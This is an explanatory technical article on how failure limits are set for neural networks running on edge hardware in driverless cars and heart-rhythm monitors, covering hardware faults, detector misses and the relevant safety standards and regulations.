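# Correctness requirements for neural networks on edge hardware in medical devices and automated driving

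## Why neural networks in cars and medical devices must keep giving correct output

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers tuned on examples, rather than from rules that a person wrote. Driverless cars use neural networks to find pedestrians and vehicles in camera images, and medical devices use them to find disorders in signals such as the heartbeat. The network often runs on an edge device, a computer inside the vehicle or medical device that does not depend on a remote server. Its output almost directly determines whether the car brakes or the patient gets an alert, so a wrong output can injure someone before anybody notices.

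A neural network can give wrong output because its chip is disturbed or damaged, even if the network is well trained. It can also make mistakes when the chip works perfectly, such as failing to recognise a person. A pedestrian detector in a driverless car and a wearable heart-rhythm monitor serve as examples of both problems.

### From sensor to action

A camera in the car records frames, for example thirty per second. Preprocessing software resizes each frame and rescales its pixel values to the network's input range. Then the accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to do a network's multiplications and additions quickly, runs the trained network once on the frame. This run, called an inference, produces a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Software discards the boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes across frames,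 so that the car doesn't lose track of a pedestrian the network misses once. Planning software estimates where the pedestrian may walk, picks a path and a speed, and commands the brakes. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes the same sequence of perception, prediction and planning for its cars, which use radar and laser scanners (lidar) as well as cameras.

The Apple Watch is a wrist-worn example of the chain. Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, a summary of the regulatory file on the watch's rhythm alert, describes green LEDs and light sensors that pick up the pulse. Software turns the pulse into a tachogram, the intervals between successive beats, and a classifier labels each tachogram regular or irregular. According to Apple (2020), the watch alerts the wearer only if five out of six successive tachograms are irregular within 48 hours. The alert points to possible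 atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke, and a doctor then has to confirm it. Apple calls the classifier "proprietary", so the watch illustrates the chain but not any particular network. Other wearables stick to the chest and record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal. The monitor in the running example could use either sensor. Either way, it classifies stretches of heart signal with a network on the device itself.

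### Why the network runs inside the device

In a car, the most obvious reason is the delay in getting help from remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay between its vehicles and remote staff of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. Even with staff in the United States, sending a picture and receiving an answer typically takes about 300 milliseconds, not counting the time a person needs to look at the picture. A car at 40 km/h travels about 3.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

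Connections also drop. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported on seven American companies. Several said that their vehicles often pull over when they cannot reach a remote worker in time. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told the senator that a missing answer from its staff should not affect safety, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself. For the heart monitor, the reasons are more often power and privacy. Constant radio transmission drains a small battery, and many patients would rather keep their raw heart signal, which is medical data, on the device.

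When a neural network runs locally, nothing outside the device checks each output. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. They do not watch the vehicles continuously but respond to requests from the driving software, and a pedestrian the detector has missed triggers no request. Remote staff can also be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

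A car can carry a second computer. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a system like two independent engines, which normally share the work and can each take over if the other has a fault. The fault must first be detected, however, which is difficult with silent data corruption, a wrong output produced without a crash or warning. Waymo also lists separate collision avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car when the primary system does not respond. These seem better suited to silent data corruption because they monitor the road rather than the computer.

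Rech (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, put the requirement for object detection at 40 or more frames a second, which leaves at most 25 milliseconds per frame. In Rech's view, that is too little time to run every instruction twice, and duplicate hardware can cost too much for the car market. Waymo's design shows that a taxi operator can bear the cost, but it is weak evidence that makers of family cars can, and weaker evidence that makers of watches can.

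### Weights, activations and faults

A network consists of layers, and each layer mostly computes weighted sums. The weights are numbers fixed in training. The device keeps them in memory and reuses them for every input. The activations are intermediate values that the network computes anew for each frame or stretch of signal. Each output of a layer has the form $y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$, where the $w$ are weights, the $x$ are activations from the previous layer, $b$ is a fixed offset and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

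*Special Session* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the classical accelerator as a two-dimensional grid of processing elements. Each element repeatedly multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the product to a running sum. To save memory and energy, designers usually quantize the network, which means replacing its fractional numbers with small integers. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) gives 8-bit integers as a typical format on such chips. For example, the integer 25 multiplied by a scale of 0.02 represents a weight of 0.5.

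Faults, errors and failures are different things. Suppose a neutron disturbs the memory cell holding the top bit of 25, the integer that stores the weight 0.5. This disturbance is the fault. The memory now holds −103, so the network computes with −2.06 instead of 0.5, and this wrong internal value is the error. If the detector then misses a pedestrian and the car does not brake, that behaviour is the failure. If the neutron had hit the lowest bit instead, the weight would have become 0.48, probably with no consequences.

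A soft error is a flipped bit that leaves no lasting damage to the chip. It can still affect more than one frame, because a corrupted weight stays wrong until the device rewrites it. A permanent fault is lasting damage or a defect, such as a bit stuck at 1, and it corrupts every computation that uses the affected circuit. Engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A device rated at 100 FIT fails on average once in ten million hours, so if a million of them run at once, one fails every ten hours on average.

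### Three causes of wrong output

Random hardware faults, whether soft or permanent, occur in individual devices at unpredictable times, though engineers can estimate how often they occur. Liu and colleagues point out that image blur or noise enters a network only through its input, whereas a hardware fault can also alter weights, intermediate values or the arithmetic itself.

A design or software mistake is present in every copy of a product from the start and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. One example is the Zio AT, a chest-worn ECG monitor made by iRhythm. It sends arrhythmia events over a wireless link for review, up to a limit of 100 events that the patient triggers and 500 that the device detects. Beyond that limit, as MassDevice quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), "the patient's data stops being transmitted for review/reporting". FDA inspectors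 recorded that the device did not alert the patient when this happened, even though the missing events could include life-threatening ones such as ventricular fibrillation. Cardiovascular Business reports a link between the limit and several missed arrhythmias, including two in patients who died. iRhythm called the limit a "design limitation and not a nonconformance". Even if the hardware were sound and the device classified every heartbeat correctly, the doctor would not receive events beyond the limit.

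Performance insufficiency is a wrong output from a network running on sound hardware, because the network learned its task imperfectly. It may fail every time on a pedestrian in an unusual costume or a heart rhythm that was rare in the training data. A spare chip does not help, because two working computers running the same network on the same image miss the same pedestrian. A spare does help against a random hardware fault, which is unlikely to hit both computers at once. This difference is much of the reason engineers use different methods to address the two problems.

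### What "correct" can mean

Under the strictest definition, an output is correct only if it is bit-identical to what a fault-free run of the same network would have given. A looser definition requires only the same decision, such as the same label for a heart rhythm. The output must also be right about the actual patient or street, which neither definition guarantees. It must arrive in time for the brakes or the patient to act on it.

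An output can pass any of these tests and fail another, as four hypothetical frames from the pedestrian detector show.

| What happens | Bit-identical | Same decision | Right about the world | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit lowers a pedestrian's confidence score from 0.91 to 0.90 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The network runs without any fault and misses the pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
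| A flipped bit makes the network find a pedestrian it would otherwise miss | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The right boxes reach the planner after the car has passed the point of braking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The failure rate an engineer reports depends on how "correct" is defined. Rajappa, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *SMART*, put a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, in a neutron beam while it ran a network that reads handwritten digits. They counted an error as tolerable if the output numbers changed but every digit kept its label, and as critical if a label changed. Across four versions of the program, 104 test runs gave altered output, and no label changed in 98 of them. The version without any protection had 11 altered runs, none with a changed label. Their method scales the beam result down to the natural flow of similar neutrons at sea level, which gives that version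 a rate of about 0.08 FIT (failures per billion hours) if correct output must be bit-identical. They observed no failures when counting only changed labels, but 11 events are far too few to conclude that the rate is zero.

An object detector can output dozens of boxes for one frame, so "the same decision" needs a definition. Rech treats a shift of a few millimetres in an object's position as tolerable and a missed or invented object as critical. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, call a frame corrupted when a fault changes the number of missed or falsely detected objects in it. Under their rule, a fault that happens to correct one of the network's own mistakes still counts as corruption, which is reasonable for measuring hardware, although a passenger would not consider that fault harmful.

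How quickly a network must give its output also depends on the use. The car has a fraction of a second to respond. According to MedTech Dive, regulators cleared the Zio AT for patients outside critical care who do not need real-time monitoring, so a delay that would be fatal in a car can be harmless for them. The Apple Watch leaves at least 15 minutes between readings, so its alert comes at least an hour after the first irregular reading.

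### What 99.9% accuracy leaves over

A detector that processes 30 frames a second performs 108,000 inferences an hour. If it is right on 99.9% of frames, it makes about 108 errors an hour. A heart monitor that classifies each ten-second stretch of signal performs 8,640 inferences a day, and at the same accuracy about nine of them are wrong.

A pedestrian detector that runs at 30 frames per second with 99.9% accuracy gets about 108 frames wrong in an hour. Most of these errors do no harm if they are scattered through the hour, because the next frame corrects each one a thirtieth of a second later, before the tracker drops the pedestrian. If the same 108 frames are consecutive, the accuracy is still 99.9%, but the detector misses the pedestrian for 3.6 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 40 metres.

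Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked out how many misses a particular car could survive. Their detector used lidar at 10 frames a second, and the hazard was a stopped car ahead, but the reasoning would be the same for a pedestrian. The tracker dropped an object after nine consecutive missed frames. From physics and simulation they found that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, about five frames, would cause a collision. It therefore took at least 14 misses during the approach to cause a crash. With a chance $p$ of missing the car in any one frame, and at most 55 frames in the approach, the chance of 14 or more misses is

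$$\sum_{k=14}^{55}\binom{55}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{55-k}.$$

The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames. Salay and colleagues raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, and the formula still gave a chance of only about one in 90,000 per approach. Adding crowded scenes brought the total to about one in 10,000.

Counting a crash only after a sequence of misses greatly lowers the upper bound on crashes, as a later study without this requirement shows. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the same stopped-car case to a camera detector, but conservatively counts every hazardous miss as a crash. Its upper bound on crashes per frame is more than 2,000 times higher. Its detector also missed more, but that explains only a factor of about three.

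However, the earlier estimate of the chance of a hazardous run of misses assumes that each miss is independent of the one before. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, where a detector that misses the car in one frame will probably miss it in all later frames. If one stopped car in a thousand were of a kind that the detector never detects, the average miss rate would rise only from 5.2% to 5.3%, but the chance of a hazardous run would rise by one in a thousand, which is ten times the earlier estimate.

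Permanent hardware faults also break the assumption, because a stuck bit is still there in the next frame. Qutub and colleagues tested this on a street video running at 30 frames per second. They took half a second, or 15 frames, as the critical time for reacting to a false object, and found that some single stuck bits produced "ghost" objects that persisted for at least 10 out of 15 frames. A tracker would accept such a ghost as real, and the car might brake hard for no reason. In the heart monitor, a five-out-of-six rule like Apple's filters out isolated mistakes but not an error that repeats on every reading.

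When an error occurs matters as much as how long it lasts. Missing a distant car is usually harmless, but the worst case reported by Salay and colleagues began less than 20 metres from the stopped vehicle. A heart monitor can also miss an episode without making a classification error, because it may not be checking at the time. The American College of Cardiology warns clinicians that the Apple Watch checks only about every two hours and will not detect every episode.

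Average scores can hide a network's errors or make them look more widespread than they are. The usual score for object detectors, average precision, pools the objects from all the test images into one number. When Qutub and colleagues flipped one random activation bit in each inference of the detector Faster R-CNN, its average precision on street scenes changed by less than 0.1%. Yet the flips corrupted the output for 0.7% of the images, and in those images the network missed, on average, a third of the objects it had correctly found without the fault. Flipping a bit in the weights of another detector, YOLOv3, lowered its average precision from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only a few images in a hundred were affected.

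Salay and colleagues propose counting only the misses that could contribute to a given hazard, in frames drawn from the situation where that hazard arises. This is a better measure, but it leaves less data to work with. They had only 67 suitable frames of crowded scenes, so their calculation had to use a miss rate of 11% instead of the measured 4.5% to allow for the small sample.

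## Setting the permitted failure rate

Salay and colleagues had to decide which crash they wanted to prevent before they could count dangerous misses. Engineers follow the same order when they set a permitted failure rate. They first name a hazard, such as the car hitting a person on the road, and rate how badly it could injure someone. They then define the dangerous failure, which is the specific wrong behaviour that leads to the hazard. Finally, they set how often that failure may happen and how long it may last.

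For the pedestrian detector, the dangerous failure is missing a pedestrian in the car's path until it is too late to stop. For the heart monitor, it might be reporting a normal rhythm throughout an episode of atrial fibrillation, so that the patient goes untreated and has a stroke. Each device can also raise a false alarm, by detecting a pedestrian who isn't there or an arrhythmia that isn't happening. False alarms need their own limit, because a car that braked constantly would meet a limit on misses alone, and a designer who lowers the detector's confidence threshold to miss fewer pedestrians will get more false alarms.

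### Rating the hazard in a car

ISO 26262 is the international standard for hazards that malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems cause in road vehicles. It assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the least strict requirements to D for the strictest. The level depends on severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure could cause harm) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to prevent that harm).

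| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (no such rating) | Over 10% of operating time | (no such rating) |

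A shortcut for finding the grade is to add the ratings from all the scales. The maximum, 10, gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

A driverless car in a city could kill a pedestrian it hits, so severity is 3. Pedestrians are close to the car's path for well over a tenth of its driving time, so exposure is 4. Nobody is at the wheel, and engineers cannot count on the pedestrian to get out of the way, so controllability is 3. The total is 10, which makes this an ASIL D hazard. The engineers then write a safety goal, for example that a failure to detect a pedestrian must not cause the car to hit one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the goal and the technical requirements derived from it get the same ASIL as the hazard.

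The grade would be lower in a car with a driver. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case for SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a car that a person drives. It rates the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but it also rates controllability as high, because the driver can brake. With the same exposure as in the city example, that would be roughly severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 1, or ASIL B. The same network in a driverless car would get ASIL D for a missed pedestrian. False braking can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) reports on a workshop about the same prototype, which concluded that the main hazards came from false braking, because it might lead to rear-end collisions.

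The high controllability rating assumes that the driver is watching the road, but drivers may be less likely to watch the better the system works. Engineers can also use the method where no human supervises the vehicle. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a vehicle for roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway.

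A car can meet an ASIL D goal without every part meeting ASIL D by itself. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes cars that combine ASIL D braking and steering with ASIL B perception software. ISO 26262 permits such a split if independent parts each satisfy the same requirement, for example a camera detector and a lidar detector, each at ASIL B. Independence is hard to achieve because heavy rain degrades both sensors and engineers may have trained both networks on the same streets. The split relaxes only the requirements on the development process, and the numerical targets for random hardware failures remain those of the original goal.

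### How long a wrong output may last

The fault-tolerant time interval is how long a fault can persist before it can cause the hazard. Within that time, the car has to detect the fault and respond, such as by switching to a second computer or braking.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, has figures from which one can estimate the interval. For a car whose passengers all wear seat belts, it assumes braking at up to 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds to start an emergency stop and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. If the car is travelling at $v$ metres per second, the shortest time to collision from which it can still stop is

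$$t = \frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.1 + \frac{0.3}{2}.$$

At 40 km/h this is 1.18 seconds, or about 13 metres.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car at 40 km/h when the car is two seconds away, about 22 metres. The car needs 1.18 seconds to avoid the collision, so a fault that prevents detection can last at most 0.82 seconds, or about 25 frames at 30 frames per second. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 1.5 seconds away, the limit is 0.32 seconds, or nine frames. The 0.48 seconds that Salay and colleagues found for a stopped car falls between these two limits. If the pedestrian appears when the car is less than 1.18 seconds away, even a perfect detector cannot prevent the collision. For people who emerge from behind an obstacle, the regulation therefore requires the car only to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact.

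Engineers have to use the shortest interval they can reasonably foresee, which rules out some protections. Even a very thorough self-test each time the car starts cannot catch a fault within 0.32 seconds if the fault appears during the journey. Such a test is still useful for finding damage in a backup that the car is not using.

Requirements also need to limit how long a network's own mistakes last when the hardware is working correctly. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the camera delivers ten images a second, and in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the network must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. This limits consecutive misses, which an average miss rate does not, but in the remaining 1% of runs the network may miss the pedestrian in any number of images.

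How quickly the heart monitor must raise an alarm depends on the rhythm it detects. An alert for atrial fibrillation can come an hour late, but ventricular fibrillation stops the heart from pumping blood, so a monitor for it must raise the alarm within seconds.

### The hardware targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 gives numerical targets only for random hardware failures, and the strictness depends on the ASIL.

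| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

The PMHF is the average hourly rate at which random hardware failures violate one safety goal. The single-point fault metric is roughly the share of the hardware's total failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the goal directly, because they are harmless or a protection controls them. The latent-fault metric excludes faults that can violate the goal directly. It is the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults that do not stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. A dead backup computer, for example, might go unnoticed until the main computer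 also fails. The targets for these two percentages stop a manufacturer from relying on reliable parts alone. A chip that hardly ever fails could meet the PMHF target without any protection, but it would miss the single-point target.

Not all of these targets are mandatory. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) lists the PMHF and single-point fault metric targets as required for ASIL C and D and recommended for B. The latent-fault metric target is required only for D and recommended for B and C.

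These values are also optional. *AURIX™ MCU*, a technical note from the car-chip maker Infineon, reproduces them from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which labels each table a "possible source" for deriving a target. A carmaker can instead derive its PMHF target from field data on a similar, well-trusted design, or from a quantitative analysis of one. It may also omit the overall rate and evaluate each possible cause of a safety goal violation separately.

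Some industry tables give a PMHF target for ASIL A, although ISO 26262 sets none. *Making Autonomous Cars Safe*, a presentation for chip designers by Stohmann and Ferlini, gives "< 1000 FIT", while the table in In Compliance has "no requirement". A supplier may adopt 1,000 FIT as an internal limit, but should not present meeting it as compliance with the standard.

The 10 FIT for an ASIL D goal cover every part whose failure could violate that goal, including the camera, the power supply, the computer and the brakes. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit that its supplier rates at 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for all the other parts. This count is cautious because the 3 FIT include faults that would not violate the goal. Stohmann and Ferlini show a system budget of 10 FIT shrinking to 1 or even 0.1 FIT for individual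 elements. An accelerator that runs the pedestrian detector may therefore have to meet a much lower limit than the one in the table.

### What 10 FIT means for a fleet

Ten FIT is $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. If one million cars each drive for an hour a day, they accumulate 365 million hours a year, and the expected number of violations is

$$10^6 \times 365 \times 10^{-8} = 3.65 \text{ a year}.$$

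This target applies to one safety goal. The goals for unintended steering and unintended acceleration each have their own target. However, a violation does not necessarily injure anyone. For example, no one is hurt if the detector stops detecting objects on an empty road and the car detects the fault in time.

At 10 FIT, about one car in 10,500 would violate the goal within 9,500 hours, which *In Compliance* takes as a car's typical operating life. A driverless taxi that works 16 hours a day reaches 9,500 hours in less than 20 months, so its maker cannot simply reuse a calculation done for a family car. The taxi's parts will wear for longer, and a fault in a rarely used backup will have more hours in which to coincide with another fault.

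### The European figure of one death in ten million hours

The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A footnote suggests a whole-vehicle figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market. The European Commission based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The footnote permits other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for automated parking but did not change the footnote.

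It is tempting to compare $10^{-7}$ with $10^{-8}$ and conclude that ISO 26262 is ten times stricter. But the figures count different events.

| | ISO 26262, ASIL D | EU footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Event counted | Violation of a safety goal, whether or not anyone is hurt | Death |
| Causes included | Random hardware failures | All causes, including missed pedestrians on sound hardware |
| Scope | One safety goal | The whole vehicle |
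| Rate | Below $10^{-8}$ per hour | $10^{-7}$ per hour |

If one violation in ten killed someone, a goal violated at exactly 10 FIT would contribute $10^{-9}$ deaths an hour, one hundredth of the European figure. The million cars in the earlier example would have 3.65 hardware violations of that goal a year, while the European figure would allow them 36.5 deaths a year from all causes. A car could meet every hardware target and still exceed the European figure if its network often failed to recognise people at night.

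*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, by Commission researchers Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), calls the footnote "merely one example" of how to use accident data and suggests that a threshold for the particular service and roads could be more suitable. It also points out that the figure doesn't account for the performance of a competent and careful driver, which the regulation requires manufacturers to consider where data exist. It lists deaths per kilometre and per trip as alternatives to deaths per hour. The choice of unit matters a lot for city traffic, because a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths an hour allows 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres for a car that averages 40 km/h, but 5 for a car that averages 20 km/h.

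### From a whole-vehicle figure to a detector's miss rate

ISO 26262 cannot supply a permitted rate for a network that misses a pedestrian on sound hardware. The abstract from ISO for the hardware part of the standard excludes the "nominal performance" of the systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from such performance insufficiencies. It sets no universal rate either, but an annex shows how to get from an acceptable rate of harm to a permitted rate of hazardous behaviour:

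$$A_H = R_{HB} \times P_{E|HB} \times P_{C|E} \times P_{S|C}.$$

Here $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of harm and $R_{HB}$ is the permitted rate of the hazardous behaviour. The remaining factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it matters, that nobody then prevents the accident, and that the accident causes harm of the given severity.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a tenth of the European limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths an hour, or $10^{-8}$, is allotted to missed pedestrians. The hazardous behaviour is missing someone near the road for longer than the tolerated duration. Suppose the person steps into the car's path in 1% of these lapses, nothing else averts the collision in half of those cases, and 20% of the collisions are fatal. One lapse in 1,000 is then fatal, so the detector may have $10^{-8} / 0.001 = 10^{-5}$ lapses an hour, or one in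 100,000 hours. This rate is a thousand times the 10 FIT for hardware, even though it is derived from a limit on deaths.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises this derivation (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448). It objects that the annex handles the conditional probabilities incorrectly, and that it treats one hazardous behaviour at a time without adding up the harm from several. The example above avoided the second problem by giving missed pedestrians only a tenth of the total, but the tenth was a guess. The paper also objects that the annex assumes the probabilities are known from field data and do not depend on the system. This seems the most serious objection for a driverless car, because field data on how often someone averts a collision come largely from cars with drivers, and a missed pedestrian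 is more dangerous when there is no driver to brake.

### Why medical devices have no common hourly rate

Medical device standards have no equivalent of the ASIL table. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

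The main difficulty with a common rate is that the same failure harms some patients far more than others. An hour without monitoring is harmless for most people with occasional atrial fibrillation, but it could be fatal for someone prone to ventricular fibrillation. Medical devices can also have benefits that outweigh their risks. A monitor that misses 5% of cases may be well worth having if the alternative is no monitor. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh a risk against the medical benefit if it cannot practicably reduce that risk to the level in its own criteria.

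An hourly hardware failure rate would also leave out most of the risk in a device like the heart monitor. Manufacturers often split the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose that the monitor fails to alert 5% of wearers who have atrial fibrillation, and that within a year 2% of those it misses have a stroke that treatment would have prevented. That is one avoidable stroke a year per 1,000 wearers with the disorder. If the hardware fails at 100 FIT, and every failure silently disables the monitor for a year, the chance of such a failure is about 0.09% a year, which leads to one avoidable stroke a year per 57,000 such wearers. These figures are again invented, but the network would have to be far more accurate, or the hardware far less reliable, for hardware failures to cause more harm than the network's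 missed alerts.

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, bases its hardware requirements mainly on what a fault would do. The manufacturer first identifies the device's essential performance, meaning the clinical functions whose loss, or degradation beyond limits the manufacturer specifies, would create an unacceptable risk. The device must stay free of unacceptable risk when any single fault is present. In the heart monitor, for example, a stuck bit might make the network label every rhythm as normal. If this would put the patient at unacceptable risk and nothing would reveal the fault, the design does not comply, even if the engineers calculate that the fault is rare. One remedy is for the monitor to run the network regularly on a stored abnormal heartbeat and warn the patient if the network does not recognise it.

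Under the single-fault rule, a manufacturer may rely on a single protection if the chance that it fails is negligible. The standard does not set a general threshold in FIT for "negligible". If a first fault could stay hidden for the life of the device, the manufacturer also has to consider a second one. The latent-fault metric addresses the same concern in cars.

IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, classifies software by the worst harm that its failure could cause. Under its 2015 amendment, class C software could contribute to death or serious injury, and class B software to a lesser injury. Class A software cannot create an unacceptable risk once protections outside the software are taken into account. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. A higher class requires more thorough design and testing, as a higher ASIL does. A network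 that watches for ventricular fibrillation would normally be class C, but the class could be lower if protection outside the software, such as separate alarm hardware, reduced the risk enough.

### Accuracy goals and false alarms

For rhythm detection, medical regulators mostly use measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the device detects, and specificity is the share of normal cases that it does not flag. The FDA's regulation for over-the-counter ECG software requires clinical testing that reports sensitivity and either specificity or positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. The regulation sets no minimum for any of these measures, so the manufacturer has to justify its own goals to the agency.

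Automated external defibrillators, found in public places, decide whether to shock a person who has collapsed. FDA approval summaries compare the performance of their rhythm detectors with numerical goals from the American Heart Association. The detector should recognise more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation and more than 75% of cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia, another dangerous rhythm. It should withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that a shock would not help. The goals are stricter about unnecessary shocks than about missed ones. A likely reason is that a shock cannot be undone, while a missed one can still be given when the defibrillator checks the rhythm again a couple of minutes later.

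These goals would be unsuitable for a wearable monitor, because a defibrillator analyses a few stretches of signal in an emergency and a monitor never stops. A monitor that classifies every 30-second window makes 2,880 decisions a day. At 99% specificity, a person with a healthy rhythm would get about 29 false alarms a day. Even at 99.9%, the number is

$$2{,}880 \times 0.001 \approx 2.9 \text{ a day}.$$

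Few people would wear such a monitor for long. If the device alerted only after two positive windows in a row, and the errors were independent, the rate would fall to about one false alarm a year. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because a loose electrode or harmless extra beats can disturb many windows in a row. The manufacturer should therefore set a limit on false alarms per day of wear, in addition to specificity per window, and measure the false alarm rate on people going about their normal lives.

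Even a result for a whole person can mislead if the disorder is rare. Suppose that a monitor has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity per person, and that 0.5% of its users have atrial fibrillation. Among 100,000 users, 500 have the disorder, and the monitor detects 475 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 99,500, which is 995 people. The share of positive results that are true is

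$$\frac{475}{475 + 995} \approx 32\%.$$

Among older patients, of whom perhaps 5% have the disorder, 83% of the same monitor's positive results would be correct. An accuracy goal therefore has to come with a description of the intended users. A monitor that is useful in a heart clinic could send two healthy people to the doctor for every sick one if a company sold it to the general public.

### The dispute over numerical targets for learned software

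Engineers disagree about whether a network should have a numerical failure target. Traditional safety standards set no such target for software. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* describes, the ASIL of software determines how rigorously it must be developed, for example which testing techniques and documents the standard calls for.

One argument against assigning software a failure probability is that its failures are systematic, unlike random faults such as neutron strikes. A program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. In Compliance argues that probabilistic methods cannot model systematic failures, and that analysts who rely on these methods may underestimate or overlook such failures. A failure probability for software can also be mistaken for knowledge when it is closer to a guess. IEC 62304 avoids the guess by assuming that the software will fail.

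Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, accept that networks fail systematically but still favour setting a target failure rate for them. Standards already set a target for the whole safety function, such as avoiding collisions, and software mistakes add to that function's real failure rate whether or not anyone counts them. Engineers can hope to remove most of the mistakes from ordinary software, but many are likely to remain in a network, and established techniques can estimate how often they will take effect.

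In one worked example, a network recognises stop signs. It fails when it reports with confidence that there is no stop sign although there is one, and gives no warning. This must happen in fewer than 0.2% of cases. A wrong answer that the system flags as doubtful does not count as a failure, because the car can then slow down. The developer also has a duty to reduce failures as far as is reasonably practicable. Without this duty, a developer who had met an easy target could stop improving the network.

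Kläs and colleagues seem right on the narrow point about determinism. A network may always miss the same pedestrian in the same image, but which images the camera records depends on who happens to cross the road. A car that drives through varied traffic will therefore miss pedestrians at some average rate. That rate matters to passengers and pedestrians, and a process requirement alone does not limit it.

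A bigger problem is where the number comes from. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* sets precise targets, including 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. The 93% comes from a worked example in a guide to assuring machine learning. The developers checked in simulation that this target worked for their prototype, but they did not derive it from an acceptable rate of injury. Another target allows false detections in 0.1% of images. At ten images a second, that would be 36 an hour if the network checked every image. The target is tolerable only because SMIRK doesn't use the network until the radar has found an object less than four seconds from collision. These targets are useful for deciding whether the network is ready for the next test, but by themselves they give little indication of how many people the car would hit.

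Regulators have so far avoided setting a single number for the permitted failure rate. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining estimates of the risk from performance insufficiencies with qualitative arguments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that negotiators at a March 2026 meeting described draft UN rules on automated driving as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Neither position rules out numerical targets within a safety case, where the manufacturer has to explain the purpose of each target.

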